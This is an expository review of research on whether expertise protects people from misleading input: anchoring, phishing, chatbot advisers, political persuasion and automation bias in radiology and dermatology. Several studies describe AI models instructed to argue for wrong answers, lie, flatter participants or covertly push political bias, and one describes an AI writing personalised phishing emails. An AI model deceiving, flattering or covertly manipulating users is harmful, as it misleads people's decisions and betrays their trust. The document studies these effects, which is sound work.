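Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale compared experts with novices in *Experts, Amateurs, and Real Estate* (1987), an experiment on anchoring. Anchoring is the tendency for a number people have just seen to pull their own estimates towards it. Estate agents and business students in Tucson, Arizona, toured a real house and read a packet of information about it and other houses nearby. The packets differed only in the house's list price, which the experimenters set between $65,900 and $83,900.

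On average, the agents valued the house about $7,400 higher when the list price was highest than when it was lowest, or 41% of the difference between the two prices. The students' average valuation rose by about $8,600, or 48%. The agents were also less likely than the students to admit using the list price. For a second, more expensive house, the agents' average valuation rose from about $114,000 to $129,000 as the list price went from $119,900 to $149,900.

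Differences in wealth or exposure cannot explain these results, because the experimenters decided which price each person saw. But sellers often set list prices with professional advice, so a sensible valuer might give them some weight. The agents' poor account of their own reasoning is more worrying than the shift in their valuations, since people who don't realise they are using a number are unlikely to correct for it when it is misleading. The agents' slightly smaller shift on the first house is weak evidence that expertise protected them, because few agents took part.

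### Phishing technical staff

Phishing is the use of fraudulent messages to get people to open a harmful link or reveal information such as a password. Technical staff should have an advantage, because they know how attackers forge addresses and websites. For its report *To Click or Not to Click* (2022), the security company F-Secure tested 82,402 employees of four organisations with simulated phishing emails.

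Two of the organisations had separate departments for IT and DevOps, the work of building and running software. In one, 24% of IT staff and 26% of DevOps staff clicked the link in the test email, compared with 25% of all staff. In the other, 21% of IT staff and 30% of DevOps staff clicked, compared with 11% of all staff. The company sent the test emails to technical and other staff alike, so heavier targeting doesn't explain the higher rates in the second organisation. But some technical employees may have clicked to investigate a suspicious link rather than because they were deceived, and two organisations are too few to show how technical staff behave in general.

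Rick Wash's *How Experts Detect Phishing Scam Emails* (2020) suggests why technical knowledge might not help. Wash interviewed 21 IT experts about phishing emails they had caught. They usually first read the email as an ordinary message and noticed that something seemed odd. They examined technical details, such as where a link led, only after they became suspicious. An expert who never becomes suspicious may therefore never use the knowledge that would expose the fraud.

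Teaching people about phishing has produced mixed results. *Who Falls for Phish?* (Steve Sheng and colleagues, 2010) found that training materials reduced people's tendency to enter information on phishing sites by 40% in a role-playing test with 1,001 participants. Some of the materials also made people slightly less willing to click on legitimate links. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Grant Ho and colleagues, 2025) found a much smaller benefit among more than 19,500 employees of a Californian hospital system. Across ten simulated phishing campaigns, trained employees failed only 1.7 percentage points less often than untrained ones. Unlike people in a role-playing test, who know they should be judging messages, employees reading their email are usually trying to get something else done.

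In a 2024 experiment with 101 people, Fred Heiding and colleagues found that 54% of recipients clicked on links in personalised phishing emails that an AI system had researched and written. Emails by human experts did equally well, while ordinary, untargeted phishing emails had a click rate of 12%. The experiment did not compare kinds of recipient, so it doesn't show whether technical staff would have been less likely than others to click on the personalised emails.

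## Conversations with an AI adviser that is always wrong

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested whether people stop following a chatbot adviser that keeps misleading them, and whether people who have studied the subject resist it better. They gave everyone the same chatbot and controlled how often it was wrong. It is hard to compare knowledgeable and ignorant people by studying fraud victims, because swindlers choose whom to approach.

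### Thirty puzzles and five conversations

Participants first answered 30 two-option questions and rated their confidence in each answer. Half of the questions were about physics and the rest were about probability, logic and general facts. For one question, participants had to work out when a jar of sourdough starter was half full, given that the starter doubled in size every day and filled the jar on day 10 (day 9, not day 5). For another, they had to decide whether the water level in a swimming pool rises or falls when someone moves a rock from a canoe floating in the pool into the water. It falls, but only 19% of people in a trial run got this right. The researchers wanted hard questions, and the students in the first two experiments got 49% right, about the same as guessing.

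Each participant then discussed five of the questions with an adviser by text message, for up to five minutes each, and answered them again. In the first three experiments the adviser was OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The researchers instructed it to argue for a particular answer and allowed it to lie, but told participants only that it might not always be correct. In the first four conversations it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the participant's group. It agreed with the participant in two of these conversations and disagreed in the other two, so people could not judge it by how often it agreed with them. In the fifth it always disagreed.

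Some participants also saw the correct answer after each conversation. Everyone in the first experiment got this feedback and nobody in the second did. In the third, the researchers decided at random who got it.

### With and without feedback

The table shows how often people adopted the adviser's answer in the fifth conversation.

| Fifth question | Adviser's record so far | With feedback | Without feedback |
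|---|---|---|---|
| An answer the person was unsure of | Always right | 95% | 90% |
| | Right half the time | 80% | 88% |
| | Always wrong | 61% | 89% |
| The person's most confident right answer | Always right | 67% | 38% |
| | Always wrong | 21% | 48% |

The top three rows come from the first two experiments, with 251 students. The bottom two come from the third, which was the harder test for the adviser. In that experiment, the adviser always argued for the wrong answer to the fifth question, which the person had already answered correctly with 95% confidence on average.

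People learned to discount a bad adviser only when they got feedback. The difference between 48% and 38% could easily be due to chance (p = .35), so the adviser's bad record had no detectable effect and probably did not make it more persuasive. Nearly half of the people without feedback gave up a right answer they had been almost sure of, on the advice of a system that had been wrong in every previous conversation.

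Feedback also made people more vulnerable when a previously reliable adviser misled them. After seeing the adviser proved right on four questions, 67% of people followed it to a wrong answer on the fifth, compared with 38% of people who had the same adviser but no feedback. Following it was reasonable, because the feedback had also shown them that they were wrong on two of the four earlier questions, both of which they had answered confidently.

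The 61% in the third row is harder to defend. These participants had watched the adviser fail four times and rated their likelihood of following its advice in a real situation at only 2.5 out of 7, but most of them still followed it on a question they were unsure about. With only two options, an adviser that is always wrong is as useful as one that is always right, because people can pick the other answer.

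People without feedback could partly tell the adviser's right answers from its wrong ones. In the first four conversations of the third experiment, when the adviser disagreed with them, they accepted 81% of its right answers and 48% of its wrong ones. People with the always-wrong adviser therefore rejected about half of its attempts to change their minds, but on the fifth question they followed it no less readily than people whose adviser had always been right. Jones and colleagues suggest that these people were confident enough to keep their own answers but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

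A different experiment found that people can use their own knowledge to learn to be wary of an AI adviser. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) reports on 888 people who took a ten-question quiz and earned money for correct answers. Some took it alone, while others chatted with a persuader who argued for the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others. People who took it alone got 70% right. When Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued for the right answer, accuracy rose to 82%, and when it argued for the wrong one, accuracy fell to 55%. But Claude became less persuasive when arguing for wrong answers, by about 1.6 percentage points with each question. People who had stayed at least 80% confident in a right answer while Claude argued against it became less willing to follow Claude afterwards, complying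 60.5% of the time, compared with 72.6% otherwise.

People who can hold on to a right answer probably know more, and might have followed Claude less often anyway. But Liu and colleagues found no such drop when the persuader was human, which makes this explanation less likely. Paying participants for accuracy may have encouraged them to keep track of the persuader's mistakes, and Jones and colleagues did not do this. The quiz was also twice as long as the series of five conversations.

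Feedback is often missing outside the laboratory. Jones and colleagues point out that people mostly ask chatbots about things they do not already know, and that the results of financial or career advice come late and depend on many other factors. Domain expertise could make up for the missing feedback only if people reliably checked answers and trusted the adviser less when they found errors.

### Human advisers and bare hints

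For the fourth experiment, Jones and colleagues replaced GPT-4.5 with GPT-5, recruited online workers instead of students, gave some of them a human adviser, and gave everyone feedback. Across all five conversations, participants ended up agreeing with the AI adviser 83% of the time and with the human one 65% of the time, including conversations in which they had agreed from the start. In the first conversation, before the adviser had any record, participants gave in to the AI in 83% of disagreements and to the human in 50%. People therefore trusted the AI from the beginning. A good record added little to that trust, but bad results lowered it.

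The human advisers were other participants, whom the researchers had told to argue for an assigned answer whether or not they understood it. Even when arguing for the right answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for GPT-5. One claimed that Mount Everest is less than a mile tall. Advisers who knew the subject, such as a physics teacher for physics questions, would have been a stronger comparison. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found no overall difference in persuasiveness between AI and humans (g = 0.02, where 0 means no difference). But results varied widely between studies, and the search for studies ended in May 2025, so newer models are missing.

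In the third experiment, some people got no conversation, only a line naming an answer as correct. These hints persuaded 17% of people on the last question, while conversations persuaded 42%. Most of the persuasion therefore came from what the chatbot said in conversation rather than from simple deference to a machine.

Flattery was the tactic most closely linked to the AI winning a disagreement. When its first message complimented the participant's intelligence or reasoning, its odds of winning were about 2.5 times as high. This tactic resembles the "expert snare" of investment fraud. But the researchers did not assign flattery at random, so the chatbot may have flattered people who already seemed likely to agree.

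### Who resisted

People with a high need for cognition, meaning they enjoy effortful thinking, resisted the adviser somewhat better. Jones and colleagues measured this trait after the conversations with three statements, such as "Learning new ways to think doesn't excite me very much." Across the first three experiments combined, the adviser's success rate was 3.9 percentage points lower for each standard deviation of need for cognition. Someone one standard deviation above average would therefore give in about 8 points less often than someone one standard deviation below. By comparison, feedback about a bad adviser made a difference of 27 points in the third experiment.

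The evidence for this link is moderate. The researchers tested ten traits, including need for cognition. After they corrected for the number of tests, the link between need for cognition and changing one's answer narrowly missed statistical significance (p = .054), but the link with changes in confidence remained significant. The estimate also combines resistance to right advice with resistance to wrong advice, so people high in need for cognition may have been better at telling the two apart, like Person C, or just more stubborn, like Person B.

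Domain expertise did not predict resistance to persuasion. Participants rated how much they had studied physics, logic and probability, from "none" to "advanced". Those who had studied more were more confident and more accurate in their first answers, but they were no harder to persuade in physics (p = .65), logic (p = .92) or all three subjects combined (p = .40). In probability, people who rated themselves as more expert were slightly easier to persuade (p = .036), though this may be a fluke given the number of tests.

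This is only weak evidence that expertise doesn't protect people, because the ratings barely captured who knew the answers. For someone with a 50% chance of getting a question right, one more unit of rated expertise was associated with an increase in that chance of less than two percentage points. Only 3% of the ratings were "advanced". Jones and colleagues recruited students at one American university and, later, online workers, but no physicists or statisticians. A course in mechanics may not help much with the canoe puzzle, whereas a physicist could work out the answer and see where the adviser's argument goes wrong. The experiments found no detectable protection from moderate, self-reported study of a subject, but they did not establish how well real experts would do.

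### Why confident, correct knowledge helped only in part

People's confidence in a particular answer predicted their resistance to the AI better than their general expertise did. Jones and colleagues pooled conversations from all four experiments in which the AI disagreed with the participant and the participant could not tell from the AI's record whether it was right. They then estimated how often the AI would persuade participants at different levels of initial confidence.

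| | At 50% confidence | At 90% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Person was right, AI argued for the wrong answer | 82% | 60% |
| Person was wrong, AI argued for the right answer | 83% | 77% |

Confidence made people who were right much harder to persuade, but made little difference to people who were wrong. It therefore made people better at telling right advice from wrong, as well as more stubborn. People who were 50% confident could hardly tell the difference, with a d′ (a measure of this ability) of about 0.04. At 90% confidence, d′ rose to about 0.49, still below Person A's 0.76.

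People who were confident and right probably had reasons for their answer and could test the adviser's argument against them. Some of these arguments were weak. For example, GPT-4.5 could rarely make a good case that the sourdough jar was half full on day 5, and it gave up in 54% of the conversations in which it had to argue for that answer. The results for bare hints, which offered no argument to test, fit this explanation. People who saw only a hint were no better at rejecting wrong answers than right ones, even when they had been very confident.

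However, the adviser talked an estimated 60% of people out of a right answer even when they were 90% confident in it. People can know an answer without being able to defend it. For example, someone may remember that the water level falls in the canoe puzzle but be unable to explain why, and then be given a fluent explanation of why it rises. When GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 argued for wrong answers, they made false claims in 94% of conversations. To reject such an argument, a person has to find the false step or trust their own answer enough to ignore the argument.

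Trusting their own answers was risky for people because confidence was a poor guide to accuracy on these questions. Of the answers they gave with at least 90% confidence, 45% were wrong. Suppose an adviser disputes 100 such answers, of which 55 are right and 45 are wrong. At the estimated rates, it would talk people out of 33 right answers and about 35 wrong ones. They would end up with 57 right answers, compared with 55 if they ignored the adviser.

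Experts whose confidence is better calibrated would do better, since more of their confident answers would be right. The puzzles were poorly suited to finding such people, because the researchers had picked questions on which the average person did no better than chance. People may also try harder when a mistake would have consequences for them. GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 were lying on instruction, whereas most AI errors at work are accidental and may come with arguments that are weaker or look more sincere.

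All the conversations took place in one session, and the researchers measured people's answers straight afterwards. Such effects may not last or build up. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) reports this result from a field experiment, although political views are probably harder to change than opinions about canoes.

### Topic knowledge and education in political experiments

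Most large experiments on AI persuasion concern politics, where there is often no right answer. Knowledge of the topic should still matter, because chatbots persuade largely by supplying information. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 language models on 76,977 people and 707 political issues. Extra training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions up to 27%. Both methods worked by getting models to use more information strategically, and where they increased persuasion, they also made the models' claims less accurate. The most persuasive messages would therefore contain more errors for a well-informed reader to catch, but also more claims to check.

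Few of these experiments test whether informed people change their minds less. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) come close in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*. They showed 1,601 Americans a message about a policy, such as paying college athletes. They told some that an expert AI model had written it, others that a human expert had, and the rest nothing about its author. The messages moved people's support by an average of 9.74 points out of 100, and the label made no detectable difference, regardless of people's prior knowledge of the policy, experience with AI tools or education.

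Gallegos and colleagues tested whether knowledge changed the effect of the label, not whether it changed the effect of the message. The test would have given the same result if informed people had moved 5 points and everyone else had moved 12, whatever the label, so it doesn't show that knowledge fails to protect people. The researchers also deliberately chose policies on which few people hold firm views.

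In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024), 299 Democrats and Republicans discussed political topics and a city budget with GPT-3.5, which the researchers had secretly made liberal, conservative or neutral. People tended to move towards the model's bias, even when it opposed their own party. The researchers had recorded education, and adding demographic variables to the analysis did not significantly change the results. Leaving out everyone who already knew something about the topics did not significantly change them either. If knowledge had strongly protected people, leaving out those who had it would probably have changed the results, but the researchers chose topics that few people would know much about, such as covenant marriage and the Lacey Act of 1900.

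### The belief that AI is unbiased

Knowledge of AI could also protect people by correcting a mistaken idea of what the chatbot is trying to do. *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* (Walsh, 2025) describes four experiments by Louise Lu, Zakary Tormala and Adam Duhachek. Participants with the same position on a policy read the same message arguing against it, but some believed a person had written it and others believed an AI had. Those who believed an AI had written it were more open to the opposing view, more willing to share the message and less hostile to the other side. They considered AI better informed than a person, less biased and less intent on persuading them.

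People can be open to a message without agreeing with it, so this result doesn't necessarily conflict with the finding that labels made no difference. Gallegos and colleagues also used less divisive topics and described both authors as experts, which may have removed much of the human author's disadvantage. Tormala warns that people may be more open to an AI's message whether or not it is accurate.

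Whoever runs a chatbot can instruct it to take sides, so it is unsafe to assume that AI is impartial. People with some AI knowledge should know this, but the participants in Jones and colleagues' first experiment were unsure. After an adviser had misled them four times out of four, they rated honest error and deliberate instruction to mislead as about equally likely explanations (5.7 and 5.9 out of 7), although the model could have answered correctly if the researchers had let it.

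Doubts about a chatbot's neutrality do seem to make it less persuasive. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) found this in an experiment where people discussed a misconception with a model after reading that such models are biased. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) tested a more general warning, which explained in a few sentences that language models sound confident, can follow instructions to persuade, and may present only one side. The 3,208 participants discussed politics with a model that was trying to change their views, and those who had seen the warning changed their attitudes about 48% less than those who had not. Also telling people which side the model would argue for added no detectable benefit.

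The effect was modest in absolute terms, about 2 points on a 100-point scale. The warning did not detectably lower people's trust in generative AI as a whole, so it probably did more than spread general suspicion. But every conversation was with a model instructed to persuade, and most of the issues had reasonable arguments on both sides, so Orchinik and Rand could not show whether people who had read the warning would still accept a sound argument. The same doubt applies to other lessons that reduce persuasion, such as the role-playing exercise in *Train Yourself as an LLM*.

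There is less evidence that people's existing knowledge of AI protects them. Fisher and colleagues asked participants whether they knew more or less about AI than the general population. They report that greater knowledge was associated with less influence, but the link was clear only for Democrats discussing conservative topics, and two other results fell short of statistical significance. They also describe adding AI knowledge to their analysis as a control variable. That shows whether knowledgeable people's opinions moved differently overall, but not exactly whether a biased model moved them less.

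About 54% of the people to whom Fisher and colleagues gave a biased model said afterwards that it was biased, but recognising the bias made no detectable difference to how much the model influenced them. The sample was small enough to miss a moderate benefit. Timing may also matter, since Orchinik and Rand warned people before the conversation, when they could still read each claim with suspicion. Some of Fisher and colleagues' participants may have noticed the bias only after the model had changed their minds, or when the researchers asked about it.

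## Radiologists given wrong suggestions on mammograms

Most of the people whom a chatbot talked out of correct answers about canoes and sourdough had at most studied the subject. Radiologists read images for a living, so they are a better test of domain expertise. Much of the research on them builds on *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system.

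For each mammogram, the system suggested a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale on which radiologists grade breast images from harmless to very probably cancerous. The category helps doctors decide on next steps, such as a biopsy. The researchers chose the suggestions themselves, without a real AI. They made the first 10 correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 wrong.

According to Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment*, only five of the readers had long experience with mammography. The table shows how often each group chose the correct category.

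| Average experience of mammography | Readers | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% | 60 points |
| 13 months | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% | 57 points |
| Nearly 11 years | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% | 37 points |

When the suggestion was wrong, the very experienced readers were right more than twice as often as the novices, but they still chose the wrong category in over half of these cases. Dratsch had expected wrong suggestions to affect mainly less experienced readers, and said in the Radiological Society of North America's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* that the effect on experts was surprising.

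General distrust of the system doesn't explain the experts' advantage. If they had simply been more sceptical, like Person B in the example of 100 recommendations, they should have done worse than the novices when the suggestion was right, but they did slightly better. Even so, they got only slightly more ratings right overall than they would have by accepting every suggestion. Applied to the 40 test mammograms, these percentages give about 25 correct ratings for a novice and between 28 and 29 for a very experienced reader, compared with 28 for accepting every suggestion.

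The novices had some reason to defer to the system. They had only five months of practice, and it had given them ten correct suggestions in a row. They typically rated its accuracy at 9 out of 10 and their own ability at 2 out of 10.

### Help and harm in one figure

Dratsch and colleagues did not have the radiologists read the same mammograms without suggestions, so the falls of 60, 57 and 37 points combine the harm from wrong suggestions with the help from right ones.

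Suppose that, without suggestions, novices would have got 50% of the cases right and very experienced readers 70%. Right suggestions would then have raised the novices' score by 30 points, and wrong ones would have lowered it by 30. The experienced readers' score would have risen by 12 points with right suggestions and fallen by about 25 with wrong ones. On these invented baselines, experience would have reduced the harm from wrong suggestions by only about 5 points, and most of the difference between the two groups would come from the experienced readers needing less help. The 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions may also have been harder than the others.

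*Augmentation or erosion?* points out that, unlike in hospital work, the readings in the experiment had no consequences for patients, and that the error rate was far higher than in clinical systems. The experiment would understate the problem if the frequent errors made the radiologists warier, and overstate it if the low stakes made them more careless. Dratsch and colleagues showed that wrong suggestions can mislead radiologists with a decade of practice, but not how often this happens in a clinic.

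### Ear infections and years of practice

A Swedish study of ear infections did record people's unaided answers, and it had many more participants. In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues (2025) showed 21 pictures of children's eardrums to 259 primary care doctors and medical students. Participants chose between a normal eardrum, an acute infection, and fluid behind the eardrum without acute infection. They then saw the same pictures with suggestions from a fictitious AI, of which 18 were right and 3 were wrong.

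Hedman and colleagues measured automation bias by dividing the number of right answers people gave up after a wrong suggestion by the number they kept. This ratio fell steadily with clinical experience, from 1.4 among students to 0.9 among doctors with at least 11 years of practice. A second ratio compared the wrong answers people kept after a right suggestion with those they corrected. The last two columns of the table show both ratios as approximate percentages.

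| Clinical experience | Accuracy on the 3 pictures, before and after wrong suggestions | Right answers given up when the AI was wrong | Wrong answers corrected when the AI was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 35% → 17% | 58% | 48% |
| Up to 5 years | 40% → 24% | 55% | 50% |
| 6 to 10 years | 42% → 27% | 52% | 57% |
| 11 years or more | 56% → 36% | 47% | 60% |

Hedman and colleagues' results show that wrong suggestions misled the most experienced doctors, contrary to what the researchers write. These doctors' ratio was below 1, which means only that they kept more right answers than they gave up. They gave up nearly half of their right answers, and their accuracy fell by 20 points, slightly more than any other group's, partly because they had more right answers to lose.

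Experience did help people tell good advice from bad. Students were more likely to give up a right answer for the AI's wrong one than to correct a wrong answer when the AI was right. The opposite was true of doctors with 11 or more years of practice, so they were more willing than students to take good advice and less willing to take bad advice.

The evidence on wrong suggestions comes from only three pictures, which were harder than the rest even without the AI. The most experienced group had 34 members, who may have examined few ears in their years of clinical work. Some people also changed their answers for no obvious reason. They switched away from about 9% of their right answers even when the AI had suggested the same answer.

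In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Aubreville, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue, with and without AI. In 7% of cases, wrong advice led them to abandon a correct judgement. Experts with more professional experience depended less on the AI, but this was not necessarily an advantage, because the AI improved performance overall. The study therefore can't show whether experienced experts were better at recognising wrong advice or just trusted the AI less.

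### False alarms

Experience seems to protect radiologists best when the AI raises a false alarm. In Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, novices were significantly more likely than either of the more experienced groups to follow a suggestion that was too high on the BI-RADS scale.

In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) found that experience gave stronger protection. Nine radiologists each checked 20 brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in arteries), once with a commercial AI system and once without, at least four weeks apart. The system had flagged something harmless on half of the scans. Inexperienced readers were certain that there was no aneurysm at these spots 63% of the time without the AI, but only 23% of the time with it. Very experienced readers were certain 63% of the time both with and without it.

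Kim and colleagues had three readers in each group, so they could easily have missed a modest effect on the experts. But the result makes sense, because a flag marks where to look and an expert can then judge what is there. The inexperienced readers also had more to gain from the AI. They found 69% of the aneurysms without it and 100% with it, while the very experienced readers found nearly all of them either way.

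Experts may act on a false alarm they don't believe. Two of the radiologists said they would feel compelled to follow up the AI's findings for legal reasons even if they doubted them. But many readers trusted that the manufacturer had designed the software to miss very little, and they weren't very worried about aneurysms it might overlook.

### Cancers that the AI missed

Experienced readers did much worse when a real AI system failed to flag a cancer. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, tested ten readers with a median of 14 years' experience from the breast screening programme of Britain's National Health Service (NHS). The readers first examined 60 cases alone while cameras tracked their eyes. Six weeks later they read the same cases with a commercial AI system that marked suspicious areas. The researchers deliberately included many cases that the AI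 had got wrong. It had missed the cancer in 14 and raised a false alarm in another 14.

On the 14 cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity, or the share of cancers they caught, fell from 71% when they worked alone to 39% when they worked with the AI. This is a drop from about ten cancers to between five and six, so with the AI these specialists missed nearly half of the cancers they could find alone.

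Readers correctly cleared 39% of these healthy women when the AI had falsely flagged them, compared with 21% when they read alone, which is the opposite of what automation bias would predict. They may have become better at judging suspicious areas, but they may also just have been more reluctant to call women back for tests. With the AI, they called back fewer women with missed cancers as well as fewer healthy women.

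The AI's scores could explain some of this reluctance. The AI scored each area it marked from 0 to 100 for suspicion. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows one normal mammogram on which the AI marked three areas but scored none above 35. Six of the ten readers had raised a false alarm when they read it without the AI, but only two did with the AI. The low scores may have reassured them.

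The Swedish study *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* reports a similar pattern. With AI support, radiologists' sensitivity fell by 7%, and their specificity, the share of healthy women they cleared, rose by 28%. The average time two readers took on an examination fell from 21 seconds to 13.

All of the NHS readers read the cases first without the AI and then with it, so some of the change could come from rereading them. Most had little experience of using AI. Long experience of reading mammograms did not prevent a large drop in performance, but the study included no novices, so it doesn't show whether their performance would have dropped more.

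### Looking less

The readers' eyes paused on the image less often for cancers that the AI missed, 0.44 times a second compared with 0.47 without the AI. Each pause was slightly shorter on the false alarms. Taib and colleagues, quoted in Hall's *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (2026), attribute the undetected cancers to "reduced search effort and fewer pauses" when the AI failed to highlight the right area.

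This matters for expertise because mistakes in reading images come mainly from how radiologists inspect the image rather than from ignorance, according to *Discrimination of Radiologists' Experience Level Using Eye-Tracking Technology and Machine Learning*. A radiologist may never look at the diseased area, or may look at it without recognising the disease. *Microsaccade Dynamics Enhance Nodule Detection and Discriminate Reader Expertise Levels* adds that readers fail to recognise some abnormalities because they look too briefly, and dismiss others even after looking long enough.

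Knowing what a tumour looks like helps a radiologist only if they look at it for long enough. A specialist who searches an area less because the AI marked nothing there may miss a cancer they know how to diagnose. Similarly, the IT experts who caught phishing emails examined the technical details only after something had made them suspicious.

The eye-tracking results fit this explanation but do not prove it. Readers typically spent 25 seconds on a case without any marks, and over that time the difference in pause rate adds up to less than one pause. Such a small change seems unlikely to explain the loss of nearly half the cancers, unless readers skipped the places that mattered most, which an average rate cannot show. Taib and colleagues also found that gaze changed only when the AI was wrong. Readers did not know when it was wrong, so if an absence of marks made them relax, they should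 also have searched less on the mammograms of healthy women that the AI had correctly left unmarked. But there were only six such cases, probably too few to show a difference.

Specialists did far better in a study where they only had to interpret findings, not search images for them. Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, gave 20 radiology residents written descriptions of breast images, each with an AI estimate of the risk of cancer. Residents in their first three years chose the right next step in 77.3% of cases when the estimate was right and 45.3% when it was wrong. For residents in their fourth or fifth year, who had all completed a rotation in breast imaging, the figures were 90.7% and 89.3%.

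The advanced residents may also have been nearly immune because the errors were so obvious, and smaller errors might have misled them. The wrong estimates differed from the right ones by at least 33 percentage points, and the residents typically rated their confidence in the wrong estimates at 1 out of 5.

### Heat maps

In *Evaluating Cognitive Biases in AI-Assisted Mammography Interpretation* (2026), Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues tested whether heat maps help radiologists resist wrong AI suggestions. A heat map colours the parts of an image that most influenced the AI's output. Six breast radiologists, two at each of three levels of experience, read 200 mammograms without AI, then with AI suggestions, and then with both suggestions and heat maps. The researchers had secretly moved 30% of the suggestions up or down by one BI-RADS category.

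AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports that when the AI's suggestion came first, the least experienced radiologists followed 41.7% of the altered suggestions and the most experienced followed 30.0%. Heat maps reduced this to 20.0% for the least experienced and about one in six for the most experienced. Without heat maps, the two groups differed by only seven cases out of 60, and with two people at each level, the difference could reflect individual habits.

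Showing the suggestion only after radiologists had formed their own view made little difference. Across all six, the altered suggestion prevailed in 33.9% of cases when it came second, compared with 36.1% when it came first. This casts some doubt on the common advice, which Pesapane also gives in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, that radiologists should form their own reading before they look at the AI's.

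Heat maps may help less when the AI makes a real mistake. If the researchers altered the suggestions but left the maps as the AI had produced them, a map would sometimes have contradicted the suggestion beside it and revealed the error. But an AI that really mistakes a harmless spot for a tumour would probably highlight that spot. The fake system in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment also displayed heat maps, and its wrong suggestions misled most readers. Pesapane warns that a heat map can make a wrong assessment more convincing. The radiologists were also seeing each mammogram for the third time when they got the maps, which may have helped them.

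### When the AI is usually right

The AI in these experiments was wrong in a seventh to about half of the cases. A more accurate system can help radiologists look in the right places. RSNA's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* describes an eye-tracking study by Jessie Gommers and colleagues in which 12 radiologists read mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had breast cancer. With AI support, the radiologists judged the mammograms more accurately and spent more time looking at real lesions.

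AI-supported screening also found more cancers in a Swedish randomised trial of 105,934 women. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 with standard reading. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were no more common with AI (1.55 per 1,000, compared with 1.76).

These results are compatible with serious overreliance on the AI in the rare cases where it misses a cancer. If an AI missed 10 of every 100 cancers, and readers' sensitivity on those 10 fell from 71% to 39%, as it did among the NHS readers, they would miss about three more cancers. They could make up for this by finding four more among the other 90.

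## Lay people, medical students and doctors judging skin conditions

The mammography experiments tested few highly experienced readers and no lay people. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested 623 lay people, 320 medical students and 153 primary care doctors. Nature Medicine published the study in August 2026. An AI system's mistakes misled the lay people but did not detectably reduce the doctors' accuracy. This is the strongest evidence so far that domain expertise protects people from overreliance, but the doctors' task was so hard that they would have gotten few answers right without the AI, which left little room for its mistakes to reduce their accuracy.

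### Moles and rashes

Each lay person looked at 12 photographs of moles and decided which were harmless and which were melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. They had first read a short lesson on the warning signs, such as an asymmetrical shape or an irregular border. The AI was right about 10 of the 12 photographs.

The doctors and medical students saw photographs of rashes and other skin conditions and typed in up to three possible diagnoses, with the most likely first. The answer box offered 445 diseases. Most of the photographs showed eczema, Lyme disease, a harmless rash called pityriasis rosea, or a rare cancer called cutaneous T-cell lymphoma. The doctors had practised for an average of six years. On average, the AI was right on 9.5 of each doctor's 12 cases.

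Xu and colleagues randomly assigned people to one of four versions of the AI, all of which gave a diagnosis and a confidence level. One version gave only these, while the others added a heat map, a set of similar photographs with the same diagnosis, or a written explanation by GPT-4V, an OpenAI language model that can interpret images. The researchers gave GPT-4V the diagnosis the AI had already made, right or wrong, and asked for brief reasons based on the photograph. They also told it to list only criteria it was certain of, which they acknowledge may have made it sound more confident.

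The researchers also varied when people saw the AI's output. Some first judged each photograph without it, then saw it and could change their answer. Others saw the output from the start, then reconsidered their answer with it hidden.

### Lay people and persuasive explanations

AI raised lay people's accuracy from 69.7% to 75.8%. They became better at recognising harmless moles but no better at recognising melanomas. The table shows how their accuracy changed, in percentage points, with each version of the AI.

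| Version of the AI | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Written explanations helped most when the AI was right and did the most harm when it was wrong. Neither effect differed significantly from that of showing the AI's prediction alone, but the overall pattern of larger gains and larger losses was statistically significant (p = .035).

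Written explanations also gave the largest overall improvement, 7.7 points compared with 4.8 for the bare prediction, because the AI was usually right. If the effects in the table stayed the same for less accurate systems, written explanations would be better than a bare prediction as long as the AI was right more than about 58% of the time. People can therefore benefit from a persuasive explanation even if it doesn't help them spot errors.

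Lay people seem to have paid little attention to how good the explanations were. Three dermatologists rated the explanations for accuracy and usefulness. When the AI was right, poorly rated written explanations helped lay people more than poorly rated heat maps or similar photographs did.

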